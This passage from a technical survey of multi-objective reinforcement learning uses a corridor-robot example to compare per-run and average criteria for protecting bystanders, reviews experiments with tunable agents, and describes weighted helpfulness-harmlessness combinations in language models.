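Under SER, mixtures make Wait unnecessary, and the three-to-one mixture is best. Under ESR, Wait is best, because it meets the floor in every run and still earns 4 on the task. Randomizing can't improve on it, because a mixture's average utility can't exceed that of the best policy in it.

The criteria can differ greatly. Roijers and colleagues gave an early example in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but has zero utility in every run.

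ESR isn't always more cautious than SER. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two lotteries. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) nine times out of ten and (10, 2) otherwise. If the utility is the sum of the squares, the first lottery scores higher under SER, 18 to 12.02, but the second scores higher under ESR, 19.4 to 19, because squaring gives the rare 10 a large weight. Judging each run separately protects bystanders only if the utility function penalizes bad runs heavily enough.

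### When different people meet the robot

The usual advice is to use SER if the user cares about results over many runs and ESR if a single run matters. Hayes and colleagues, in their practical guide, give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones and the average matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to succeed. A single run also matters for a patient who has one chance to choose a treatment. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues make the same contrast with a power station, which may face an annual pollution limit or a fine for every day above a certain level.

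The flexible employer's arrangement works because the same person is late on Monday and early on Tuesday. In a corridor, one pedestrian meets the yielding robot on Monday and gets 6, while another finds the corridor empty on Tuesday and gets 10. Tuesday's outcome does not compensate the first pedestrian. Someone who passes through only once is in the same position as the patient, which favours the per-run criterion.

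However, a floor on every run can increase the total harm. The even mixture delivers as much as Wait, and its average welfare is 8 against Wait's 7.5. A pedestrian who doesn't know which kind of run they will meet, and who cares only about expected harm, should therefore prefer the mixture. People who use the corridor every day are also more like the commuter, because their good and bad encounters partly balance out.

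A strict per-run floor is also impractical if harm can happen by chance. Suppose Wait had a 1% chance of dropping below the floor because somebody walked in unexpectedly. If a single breach counted as infinitely bad, the robot could never enter the corridor. With the penalty of 20, Wait's average utility would fall only from 4 to 3.8. But under a finite penalty, the robot will break the floor if it gains enough by doing so. At any penalty below 4, it would do better to yield on every run and break the floor each time. Choosing the size of the penalty is therefore as much a decision about bystanders as choosing the level of the floor.

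Neither criterion scores each person separately. If ten people share a corridor, a total of 7.5 may not show that one of them was badly frightened. The designer could give each person a separate score, and Hayes and colleagues describe a way to compare such scores for fairness. Their method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes running totals, which gives the Lorenz vector. Scores of 2 and 6 become (2, 8), and scores of 4 and 4 become (4, 8), so the equal split dominates.

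Measuring inequality before or after averaging over runs can also give different results. Suppose a robot gives one person 8 and the other 0, then swaps them on the next run. The average is 4 each, which looks equal, although each run is as unequal as possible. Judging each run separately seems better for serious harm to people who meet the robot once. The average is easier to defend for small inconveniences that the same people share over many days.

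### Keeping count during the run

With a per-run floor, as with the Chebyshev rule, the robot's best action depends on the reward it has already accumulated in the run, so its state has to include that reward. This is called an augmented state. Under ESR, the right quantity to store is the actual total from the current run. The robot doesn't need to store it if it reaches each state with the same accumulated reward every time, as in some deterministic environments.

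Vamplew and Foale (2026) show how much the running total can matter with a two-step example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. On the first step, the agent receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever it does. On the second, it chooses between the same two rewards. The utility is the smaller of the two totals, a simple fairness rule, so the two numbers could represent the welfare of two bystanders.

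An agent that observes the first reward chooses the opposite one on the second step, so every run ends at (4, 4), with a utility of 4. An agent that sees only its current state can't know which choice is right. Half its runs end at (8, 0) or (0, 8), with a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

### Measuring harm after deployment

An agent that uses an augmented state must keep receiving its rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning, because it needs them to update the running total. According to Vamplew and Foale, earlier research had overlooked this requirement. An agent with one reward and a fixed policy doesn't need rewards after deployment. Neither does a weight-conditioned policy that uses a weighted sum, since past rewards don't affect its choices.

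An agent that plays a video game or trades online can observe the same rewards after deployment as in training, but a physical robot may not be able to. Vamplew and Foale cite robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids using rewards measured by thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers. A robot with a single objective doesn't need that equipment after deployment, but one with an augmented state does, and if the equipment breaks, the robot can't follow its policy even though it still sees its surroundings. Training in a simulator creates the same difficulty, because rewards there often depend on internal variables that no real sensor measures.

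A per-run floor on bystander welfare is hard to enforce outside a simulator. A simulator can record exactly how close the robot came to each simulated pedestrian and how frightened that pedestrian was. A robot in a real corridor would have to sense this, for instance by measuring distances or watching people's reactions. Some harm would come to light only after the run, when the robot could no longer adjust.

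Vamplew and Foale's remedy is to train a reward model, which estimates the reward from the state, the action and the next state. Most work on reward models has to infer rewards from demonstrations or people's preferences. This task is easier because the true rewards are available during training, so the model can learn directly from recorded examples. After deployment, the agent adds up the estimates instead of real rewards.

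However, the reward model learns average rewards. In a second version of the example, the agent can also take a different first step, which leads to a guaranteed total of (3, 3). When the agent observes its rewards, it should ignore this option, since the original route gives a utility of 4 every time. If the developers then deploy the same policy with a reward model, the model's estimate after the first step is (2, 2), the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The agent never encountered that total in training, so its behaviour may be arbitrary. Any action it takes will be wrong half the time, giving an average utility of 2.

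An agent trained with the reward model from the start would learn that it can't tell the two outcomes apart, and would take the safe route for a utility of 3. Missing rewards reduce utility from 4 to 3 if the developers plan for them and to 2 if they don't. The corridor robot's developers therefore have to decide before training whether it will be able to sense harm in the field, even if they set the level of the floor later.

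The reward model works best when harm shows in the next state. In the example, both outcomes lead to the same next state, so the model cannot tell them apart. If a frightened pedestrian visibly steps back, the next state is different, and the model can in principle score the encounter correctly. Small errors also add up over a run. If the model overrates each encounter by 0.2, the running total is 2 too high after ten encounters. A run that seems to have just met a floor of 7 has really ended at 5.

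Vamplew and Foale support their argument with these two worked examples and train no agents. They suggest borrowing methods from research on agents that have extra information during training but not after deployment. One such method trains a policy with the full information, then uses it to derive a second policy that doesn't need the extra information. Under SER, using a reward model is less of a compromise because, according to earlier work they cite, the augmented state should contain expected rewards even when the true ones are available.

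### Random outcomes and dominated policies

A different weakness of an average criterion is that the right action can depend on what happens in other runs. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) illustrates this with a small game, Space Traders. The agent carries a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. It earns 1 on the first objective if it gets back, and loses points on the second for travel time. Each way, it can take a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, a slower indirect route that is always safe, or an instant teleporter that works 85% of the time. The aim is to be as fast as possible while succeeding on at least 88% of runs.

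| Way out | Way back | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.61 |

The best of the game's nine deterministic policies is to go out directly and return indirectly. A value-based method such as Q-learning fails to learn this policy.

1. At planet B, the direct route home succeeds 90% of the time and is faster than the indirect one. It meets the 88% requirement, so the agent takes it.
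2. At planet A, the agent now assumes a direct return. Going out directly would give only 81% overall, and teleporting 76.5%, so only the indirect route meets the requirement.
3. The agent ends up going out indirectly and returning directly. This succeeds exactly as often as the best policy but takes 5.4 units longer, so the best policy dominates it.

An augmented state doesn't help, because the agent has always earned 0 on the success objective when it reaches planet B, whichever route it took. The agent instead needs to know that one run in ten on the direct route out never reaches B.

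Vamplew and colleagues credit the planning researchers Daniel Bryce, William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati with identifying the cause in 2007. In their example, an action leads to one situation 20% of the time and to another 80% of the time. In the rare situation, the planner can choose certain success at a cost of 50 or a 50% chance of success at a cost of 10. In the common one, it can get a 75% chance at a cost of 30. If each situation must reach 60% success, the planner has to choose certain success in the rare one, and the average cost, including 1 for the first action, is 35. If only the average must reach 60%, it can choose the 50% chance instead, which lowers the average cost to 27 and overall success to 70%. If success meant that nobody got hurt, the reduction in cost would come entirely from raising the chance that someone is hurt in the rare situation from zero to 50%.

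In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) trained each method 20 times on Space Traders. They repeated the tests with a learning rate that shrank to zero, which reduces the effect of lucky or unlucky episodes late in training.

| Method | Best policy found, constant learning rate | Best policy found, shrinking learning rate | Weakness |
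|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-objective Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Settles on the dominated policy |
| Reward of −1 for a failed trip | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 after the researchers added a stop on the direct route out |
| Statistics about other runs | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 after they swapped the travel times of the two legs |
| Choosing a complete policy at the start of each run | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Needs a separate estimate for every possible policy |

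With the shrinking rate, ordinary Q-learning chose the dominated policy in all 20 runs, so its one success was due to noisy estimates. When the threshold is hard, a tiny error can decide whether a policy appears to meet it. In one run, the policy that goes direct both ways briefly looked best after a lucky streak, although it succeeds only 81% of the time. Similarly, a few quiet days could make a reckless policy appear to meet a bystander floor.

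None of the repairs works in general. The −1 penalty only helps if it arrives before the agent has to choose its way home. The method that keeps statistics on other runs also counted exploratory runs, which distorted its estimates. Choosing complete policies avoids the error in principle, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

If randomness is acceptable, a mixture of policies avoids the problem. Vamplew and colleagues calculate that teleporting out and returning indirectly on 65% of runs, and taking the indirect route both ways on the rest, succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 units on average, which beats the best deterministic policy on both objectives. Methods that adjust the whole policy at once also avoid the problem, but they usually produce random policies too. Switching to ESR removes the dependence on other runs, but an 88% requirement makes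 no sense for a single run, which either succeeds or fails. The agent would then have to take the indirect route both ways, which takes 22 units.

### Which policies to keep for a per-run choice

If somebody chooses the utility function after training and applies it to each run, the Pareto front of average returns can leave out the policy they want. Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, give the example of two medical treatments that the patient scores on effectiveness and comfort. Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). A averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B. But a patient who wants a balance and multiplies the two scores gets 0 from A every time and 0.2025 from B.

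The same thing can happen in the corridor if a policy earns (16.2, 0) on half its runs and (0, 12.2) on the other half. Its average is (8.1, 6.1), so an algorithm that compares averages would delete Yield, and the operator could no longer choose a robot that gives way every time.

Training therefore has to keep the whole distribution of outcomes for each policy. In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes and colleagues compare distributions using a form of stochastic dominance, an idea from economics. One policy dominates another if its chance of ending at or below both levels is no higher for any pair of levels on the two objectives, and is lower for at least one pair. The policies that no other policy dominates form the ESR set. Hayes and colleagues tested an algorithm for finding this set on two problems in which each run is a single choice.

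Röpke and colleagues further require the dominating policy to be better on at least one objective taken alone. Their distributional undominated set contains the whole Pareto front and policies such as treatment B. They also define a smaller set, the convex distributional undominated set, which drops any policy that a mixture of others dominates.

The guarantee that the smaller set is sufficient covers only utility functions in which an extra unit of one objective is never worth more when the other objective is high than when it is low. A floor with a fixed penalty meets this condition, because a breach subtracts the same amount however much the robot delivered. Rules that reward balance, such as the product or the smaller of the two scores, do not meet it, so the guarantee does not cover the patient's rule in the treatment example.

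Suppose one policy earns (10, 10) or (0, 0) and another earns (11, 0) or (0, 11), with equal probability in each case. The second dominates the first by the distributional test, so the algorithm deletes the first, even though somebody who judges each run by its lower score would get 5 on average from the first policy and 0 from the second.

Keeping distributions also makes the sets much larger. Röpke and colleagues adapted Pareto Q-learning to store distributions and ran it on random two-objective problems, five of each size. They had to round the distributions and merge similar ones to keep the sets manageable during learning.

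| | 5 states, 2 actions | 10 states, 3 actions | 15 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average running time | 1 minute | 1 hour 49 minutes | 17 hours |
| Policies in the distributional undominated set | 13 | 372 | 639 |
| Share that is also in the convex version | 96% | 61% | 53% |
| Share on the Pareto front | 40% | 6% | 3% |
| Share in the convex hull | 36% | 3% | 1% |

The largest of these problems is still tiny, but its convex version has more than 300 policies, compared with fewer than ten in the convex hull. Few people could choose sensibly from a list that long. If the designer knows that the operator will want a per-run floor, they can avoid most of this difficulty by fixing that form of utility function before training and leaving only the floor's level and the penalty open. The policy would then take both numbers as inputs, along with the accumulated reward.

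## Experiments with agents whose concern for others is set after training

One group of experiments with adjustable concern for others grew out of training games, whose designers want opponents that suit each student. An agent with one fixed policy suits only some students. The experiments use tiny worlds in which the other agents are mostly scripted programs, so the results support few conclusions about people. They do show how a trained agent behaves when its concern for others is changed.

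### A weight on another agent's gains

Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network on an 8-by-8 grid. Three green, three red and two yellow items lie in the middle of the grid, and a second agent has a hard-coded preference for the red ones. The trained agent has four weights, each between −20 and +20. Three apply to the green, red and yellow items it collects, and the fourth applies to any item the other agent collects. An episode lasts at most 30 steps.

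At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws all four weights at random and gives them to a deep Q-network along with the last three images of the grid. At every step, it uses the weights to combine the outcomes into a single reward, which it stores. This lets a designer use almost any ordinary learning algorithm, but the agent can't reuse a step under other weights, which envelope Q-learning can do. Källström and Heintz trained the agent for 20 million steps with each of five random seeds and ran 10,000 test episodes at each of four settings. For comparison, they trained a separate agent for each setting for 10 million steps.

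| Setting | Own green or yellow item | Own red item | Other agent's item | Red items taken, tunable agent | Red items taken, separate agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 10 | 20 | −20 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Cooperative | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Fair | 20 | 15 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Generous | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The competitive and cooperative settings differ only in the weight on the other agent's items. Changing it from −20 to +20 halves the number of red items the tunable agent takes. The agent also finishes in 13.6 steps instead of 17.5 because it no longer chases its rival around the grid. The further fall in red items to 0.06 comes from changing the weights on the agent's own objectives, since the weight on the other agent's items stays at +20.

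The cooperative setting corresponds to a bystander weight of 0.5, because a red item counts the same whoever collects it. No weight between 0 and 1 corresponds to the competitive setting, in which the agent gains whenever the other one loses. The competitive setting is useful in a game, but the owner of a corridor robot would not want the weight to go below zero.

The separate agents finished one to three steps faster in all four settings, but they needed 40 million training steps in total. The tunable agent got similar results with 20 million, and even with 10 million. The other agent's welfare was the number of items it picked up, and it followed the same hard-coded preference throughout.

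### A weight on collisions

A second grid by Källström and Heintz is more like the corridor. The agent has to collect two items, one in each upper corner, worth 50 points each, and the short way between them crosses a road where scripted cars drive up and down. The adjustable weights apply to each step, each step on the road and each collision.

| Setting | Per step | Per step on the road | Per collision | Average steps | Average collisions |
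|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | −20 | −50 | 28.6 | 0.00 |
| Always fast | −10 | −10 | −10 | 14.2 | 2.14 |
| Fast and safe | −5 | 0 | −50 | 20.9 | 0.44 |
| Slow and safe | −1 | 0 | −50 | 25.3 | 0.26 |

The agent responds to the weights, but its behaviour at the "slow and safe" setting is wrong. A collision there loses as many points as 50 steps, yet the agent collides about once in every four episodes to save three steps. Its average score without discounting is about 61, whereas the detour it takes at the "always safe" setting would score about 71. The network has therefore learned a better policy for these weights but does not use it. Generalized policy improvement and the envelope update are designed to correct this kind of mistake. An agent trained only for this setting does better, scoring about 70, but still has 0.15 collisions per episode.

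The "always safe" setting avoided collisions because it also penalised being on the road. That penalty applies at every step on the road, whether or not a car is near, so the network has far more to learn from than it does with collisions alone. An operator who raised only the collision weight, the obvious choice, would have got a less careful agent.

*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) applies the same idea to an agent that searches for objects in simulated houses. Its policy was trained with random weightings of the objectives. When the researchers raised the weight on safety from 0.2 to 0.9, the safety reward rose and the reward for exploring the house fell. They compared this policy with one that gives extra emphasis to a chosen objective, but whose sensitivity to that emphasis depends on a constant fixed before training. The second policy didn't produce short paths when the operator prioritised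 them. The researchers suspected that the constant was badly chosen, and trying another value requires retraining the policy.

For its weight to represent concern for bystanders, a safety reward would have to depend on the people in the house, for instance on how closely the agent passes them or how often it makes them step aside. Tuning would work the same way, as it does in Pathare and Laine's simulated lorries, but somebody would first have to measure or simulate people's comfort.

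### Hunting alone or together

O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021), in *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, applied the method of Källström and Heintz to a game in which both agents learn. In Wolfpack, two predators hunt a prey on a 16-by-16 grid with obstacles. If one catches the prey while the other is within three squares, both score a team capture. Otherwise the catcher scores a lone capture and the other gets nothing. The reward vector also has small, fixed penalties for time and for bumping into walls. The operator tunes an agent by splitting a weight of 0.97 between lone and team captures.

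The two predators trained side by side for 80,000 episodes, each with its own random split. In test games, the share of team captures rose with the weight on them. Predators with a high weight typically moved towards each other and then approached the prey from different sides. Predators with a low weight each raced for the prey.

A high weight on team captures is only loosely a concern for others, because the predator is scored on its own share of a joint catch and its partner benefits only incidentally. O'Callaghan and Mannion also found that the game was not the social dilemma they had set out to study. Measured by capture rates, cooperating was the better choice whatever the other predator did, so raising the weight never meant a sacrifice. The prey moved at random, which made it easy to catch, and O'Callaghan and Mannion suggest that a prey trained to escape might change the incentives.

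O'Callaghan and Mannion also trained agents with fixed weights, and the cooperative ones did surprisingly badly at first. Both predators were copies of the same network. They often landed on the same square, where each could see only one predator, so each acted as if it had no partner and did not approach the prey. Because they were identical, they then made the same moves until the episode ended. When the partners were trained from different random seeds, the fixed agents had slightly higher capture rates than the tunable ones. The owner of a building with several corridor robots would probably run the same network on all of them, and would want to test for this problem.

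### Priorities settled before training

Other researchers keep several objectives separate but still fix the priority between them in advance. Sandhya Saisubramanian and her co-authors put the task first and let the designer set a slack, the amount of task score the agent may give up to reduce side effects. The corridor robot chooses Rush with a slack below 2, Yield from 2 up to 6, Wait from 6 up to 10, and Stay out at 10. Unlike a weighted sum, setting a slack can lead to Wait. But the method protects the deliveries first and reduces harm to bystanders only as far as the slack allows.

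Manel Rodriguez-Soto and three co-authors reverse the priority in *Instilling Moral Value Alignment by Means of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so that no resulting policy can trade a worse moral score for a better task score. They compute the part of the convex hull needed to find a weight at which the best policy is sure to behave ethically, and an agent can then learn with that weight. This fixes the weight before the agent learns, whereas convex hull value iteration leaves it open. The method suits norms that an agent can fully obey while still doing its job. In the corridor, the weight would have to be above 2/3, and the robot would never deliver anything, because only Stay out has the highest possible welfare score.

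Peter Vamplew and three co-authors (2021) used a threshold for agents with two objectives, one for the task and one that penalizes unwanted changes to their surroundings. The agent first brings one objective up to the threshold and then does as well as it can on the other. Benjamin Smith, Robert Klassert and Roland Pihlakas followed this in 2023 with a soft maximin, a smooth rule that gives most influence to whichever objective is doing worst, much like the smoothed Chebyshev rule.

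*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) illustrates how much training it can take to find a good social weight by retraining. It studies agents that learn to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards. In one test game, Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody does the unrewarded work of cleaning. When the researchers narrowed the agents' view of the game, they retuned every learner. They tried social weights at a third, one and three times the earlier values, combined with two learning rates and two levels of encouragement for random exploration. With two random seeds for each combination, this took 24 training runs of 7 million steps per learner, even though the search started from the earlier weights instead of from scratch. Each run produces an agent with one fixed degree of concern for others.

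Someone then has to decide which run is best. In the main experiments, the researchers compared two selection rules. One favored a high total return, and the other favored high Nash welfare, a geometric mean that falls sharply if any single agent does badly. Both penalized variation between seeds. In Clean Up with seven agents, the two rules led to different settings in 6 of 21 cases, and the settings selected by Nash welfare often had a slightly lower average but varied much less between seeds. Like the caring coefficients of Alamdari and colleagues, the chosen weights are then part of the agent, so a group that preferred the other rule would have to use a different agent.

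### Changing policy when somebody is upset

*AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023) adapts the low-impact agent of Vamplew and his co-authors so that a person's displeasure can change its thresholds after training. The agent is a robot in a living room, represented as a small grid. It earns 50 points for picking up rubbish and returning home, and loses 1 for each step. It loses 50 on a second objective if it leaves the table out of place, and 50 on a third if it runs over the cat's tail. In both of the layouts tried, it can't finish the job and avoid both penalties.

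The robot compares two actions as follows.

1. Cap each action's predicted total on each objective at that objective's threshold.
2. Prefer the action with the higher capped total on the task. If they tie, compare the table, and then the cat.
3. If all three tie, compare the uncapped totals in the same order.

A threshold below the lowest possible total is always met, which switches the objective off in the first two steps. Harland and colleagues trained the robot for 4,000 episodes while rotating through eight combinations of thresholds, and then stopped all learning. They then introduced a simulated user who cared about the table, the cat, both or neither. When the user became upset, the robot checked which unwanted state had just arisen, apologised for it with a prewritten sentence, and adjusted its thresholds to give that objective priority. The researchers repeated the whole experiment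 ten times.

The method worked best in the layout where the easy route avoids the table but hits the cat. With a user who cared only about the cat, the robot started from eight combinations of thresholds. In six of them, it went from hitting the cat in every test episode to never hitting it, but damaged the table instead.

The other layout shows that a robot that switches between policies after training can use only what it has already learned. A 15-step route would have finished the job and spared the table, but the robot never found it in training. The only way it had learned to spare the table was to waste time, sometimes by repeating a useless action until the episode ended at 1,000 steps. So after it apologised to a user who minded about the table, it protected the table much more often in most starting configurations, but in those it also left the job unfinished in 60 to 70% of episodes.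 Harland and colleagues think giving up the task is right when the harm is serious enough, but here the user could have had both a clean floor and a table in its place.

When the user cared about both the table and the cat, the robot in the first layout kept the table in place but ran over the cat in every episode. It apologised each time, 800 times in all. It had correctly identified the complaint but had no policy that would resolve it.

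The robot could see the simulated user's mood perfectly, and the user was upset only by what the robot did. Even so, the robot had trouble working out what had upset the user when the table and the cat were close together. With a user who minded only about the cat in that layout, the accuracy of its apologies was between 8% and 29% in the starting configurations where it apologised at all. If the user doesn't mind what happens to the cat, the robot doesn't change its behaviour. The same would be true of a pedestrian in the corridor if the robot watched only its owner's face.

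In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a general proposal but did not test it in an experiment. The agent starts with the policy it predicts will suit the user, reads the user's reaction from a facial expression or tone of voice, and chooses another policy from those it has learned. It could estimate how far each objective fell short of the user's ideal, scale that by the strength of the reaction, and ignore anything below a set level. It could then jump to the best-fitting policy or move one step at a time along the Pareto front. Small steps look steadier to the user but take longer when a large change is needed. With small steps, a frightened pedestrian in the corridor would move the robot from Rush to Yield, and a second complaint would move it to Wait.

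Harland and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the agent learns of a mistake only after making it. Its correction also fits the last encounter, which may not resemble the next. They suggest that the agent may owe explanations and reparations as well as better behaviour. A bystander who encounters the agent only once does not benefit from the correction their reaction prompted.

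### Settling one dilemma at a time

A single weight applies everywhere, but people may want different trade-offs in different circumstances. Someone who can't stand the cold might put comfort before ecology only in winter. In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023) did not have users set weights. Their agents are buildings that share a small electricity grid. At every step, each building chooses six numbers that control how it uses its own battery, the shared grid and the national grid. Separate programs evaluate the result on the inhabitants' well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability.

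The buildings still use weights while learning. Each explores with five sets, one balanced and four that each put 0.9 on a single objective, which gives 45 candidate actions at any moment.

1. It divides each action's expected score on each objective by the score the action would have if its rewards were always the highest possible.
2. It compares these ratios with minimum levels set by the user, such as "at least 60% on ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being".
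3. If an action passes, the agent takes it without asking.
4. If none passes, the situation counts as a dilemma. The agent discards dominated actions and near-duplicates and shows the user the rest.
5. The user picks one and states the range of circumstances in which the same choice should apply. From then on, the agent makes that choice itself whenever a dilemma falls within the range.

The filtering cut the 45 actions to between two and seven, with an average of four. In a run of 10,000 steps, the user had to settle 42 dilemmas, most of them near the beginning, and after about 50 steps the agent could handle most dilemmas alone. The user was one of the researchers, who knew the system well, and Chaput and colleagues say they still need to test it with several non-experts.

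When a situation falls outside every range the user has specified, the agent asks the user, whereas a weight-conditioned policy would extrapolate without alerting anyone. A corridor robot has no time to ask when somebody steps out in front of it, however, so its owner would have to settle such dilemmas beforehand.

The scores that the user sees may also be too optimistic. Each score is an estimate of an action's value, assuming the agent keeps following the same set of exploration weights afterwards. If the user's next choice comes from a different set, the scores for the first choice no longer hold.

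To check what the agents had learned, Chaput and colleagues ran 20 policies with randomly drawn weights. Every policy did almost perfectly on at least one objective, but all of them scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on the environmental objective. The researchers concluded that the agents hadn't explored enough. As with the robot and the table, a user can't choose an outcome that training never reached.

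*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes back to weights but learns them from data on a whole society's preferences, so nobody has to state them. Its algorithm produces a reward vector that the society shares, a small number of weightings, each representing a group of people with similar priorities, and one weight-conditioned policy. Given a group's weighting, the policy behaves in the way that suits that group.

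The researchers tested this in two artificial environments with simulated people. To create the people, they trained a weight-conditioned agent by envelope Q-learning and ran it 1,000 times at each of 50 evenly spaced weightings. They kept a set of weightings that covered every point on the Pareto front the agent had found, and created several people for each weighting. The data included 200 runs of the agent's behaviour for each person.

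Each simulated person thus wants exactly what some weighted sum recommends. None of them prefers a trade-off like Wait or judges each run by its worst moment. The test shows whether the algorithm can recover weights that exist, which is a necessary first step. Real people's preferences might not fit any weighting, but the algorithm would still assign them one.

### New weights, new situations and new people

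An adjustable weight is useful only if it keeps working outside the conditions of its training. New weights have been the easiest test. Källström and Heintz drew their training weights from a continuous range, so their agent had almost certainly not trained on the exact weights they tested. O'Callaghan and Mannion trained their predators at just five splits between lone and team captures. Behaviour still changed in the expected direction at the splits in between, and also when the two predators had different settings.

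O'Callaghan and Mannion then added a third predator from a training run with a different random seed. The networks had only seen images with one other predator, so every situation was new to them. Increasing the weight on team captures still produced more team captures. Of the experiments described here, this comes closest to testing whether the adjustable weight works with a newcomer. But this newcomer had trained in the same game by the same method, unlike a person who walks into a corridor.

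The other tests were closer to the training conditions. Källström and Heintz shuffled the items and varied the speed of the cars, but the rival always wanted red items and the cars always drove up and down. Harland and colleagues tested their robot in the same two living rooms where it had trained. Their users were new in that the robot didn't know in advance what each one minded about, but they could mind only about things the researchers had already made into objectives, so someone bothered by noise would have had no way to tell the robot.

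O'Callaghan and Mannion named weighted sums as a limitation of their method. Malerba and Mannion (2021) then studied the same type of tunable agent with many non-linear utility functions, evaluated separately on each run. This setting is needed to require a minimum level of welfare in every run.

Scoring each bystander separately could also make training inefficient. According to Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, most algorithms in the field are efficient only with a small number of objectives, and most studies use between two and four. An agent with one task score and a separate welfare score for each of ten people in a corridor would have eleven objectives.

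## Adjustable weights on harmfulness in language models

Researchers have applied the same idea to large language models. A helpfulness score for each reply replaces the task score, and a harmlessness score replaces bystander welfare. The two scores conflict when a full answer could help someone do damage.

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the reply so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives a probability for every possible token. The rewards come from reward models, which are separate networks that developers train to give the higher score to whichever of two replies people preferred. One learns from comparisons of helpfulness and another from comparisons of harmlessness, often from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. Both scores arrive only when the reply is complete, so the model doesn't need a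 running total while it writes.

Developers then fine-tune the model to maximize

(1 − w) × helpfulness + w × harmlessness − β × drift.

The drift term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and it discourages strange text that happens to fool the reward models. It also smooths the effect of w. The best policy gives each complete reply a probability proportional to

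(its probability under the original model) × e^(weighted score / β),

so the probabilities change gradually as w rises. The corridor robot's sudden switch at w = 2/3 has no counterpart here unless β is very small.

Training a separate model for each weight takes a lot of computation. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) needed 102 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to train models at eleven weights. Each model had 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

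### Averaging the parameters of two models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training only one model per objective and averaging their parameters θ:

θ(w) = (1 − w) × θ_helpful + w × θ_harmless.

Both training runs start from the same model. At run time, someone picks w, a program uses it to average the two trained models' parameters once, and the result runs like any single model.

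Averaging the parameters of two fine-tuned models works because fine-tuning moves each model only a short way from their shared starting point. Rame and colleagues checked that the averaged model scored at least as high on each reward as the average of the two models' scores. Averaging two networks trained from scratch usually produces a model that performs much worse than either.

A test of the method on LLaMA-7B used one reward model for the completeness of summaries and another for their factual accuracy. Each approach was scored by the area between its Pareto front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, averaging the two trained models scored 0.367, against 0.340 for training a separate model at each of many reward weights. On Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176, against 1.186. Two training runs gave nearly the same front as many, but neither reward concerned harm.

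The method has done less well in later comparisons that included harmlessness. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that separate training consistently beat it. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best policy for a given w need not correspond to any average of the two models' parameters. Even when it does, the right averaging proportion may differ from w. Bone Soups, a 2025 refinement, trains its two models on mixed rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and accounts for the mixing when it averages them.

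### Combining models while the text is generated

Shi and colleagues also train one model per objective, but they combine the models' predictions instead of their parameters. At each step, the program chooses the token with the highest value of

p_helpful(token)^(1 − w) × p_harmless(token)^w.

This rule follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If each model is optimal for its own score, multiplying their probabilities in this way adds the two scores with the right weights. The result is exact for complete replies and approximate when the reply is chosen one token at a time.

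*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) includes a toy problem that helps show when this works. The problem has three possible replies, which can stand for a full answer, a refusal and a careful answer. The percentages below assume that the original model assigns equal probability to all three and that β is 0.25.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpful model | Harmless model | Combined at w = 0.5 |
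|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 | 72% | 1% | 21% |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 1% | 72% | 21% |
| Careful answer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 27% | 27% | 58% |

Neither model prefers the careful answer, but the combination does, and a model fine-tuned directly at w = 0.5 would have the same probabilities. With no drift term, the helpful model would always give the full answer and the harmless model would always refuse. No combination could then produce the careful answer, because its probability would be zero in both models. With a small drift term of β = 0.05, each model gives the careful answer only 0.7% of the time, so a small training error could change the combined policy a lot. Wang and colleagues proved that the possible error grows as the two models' typical replies overlap less.

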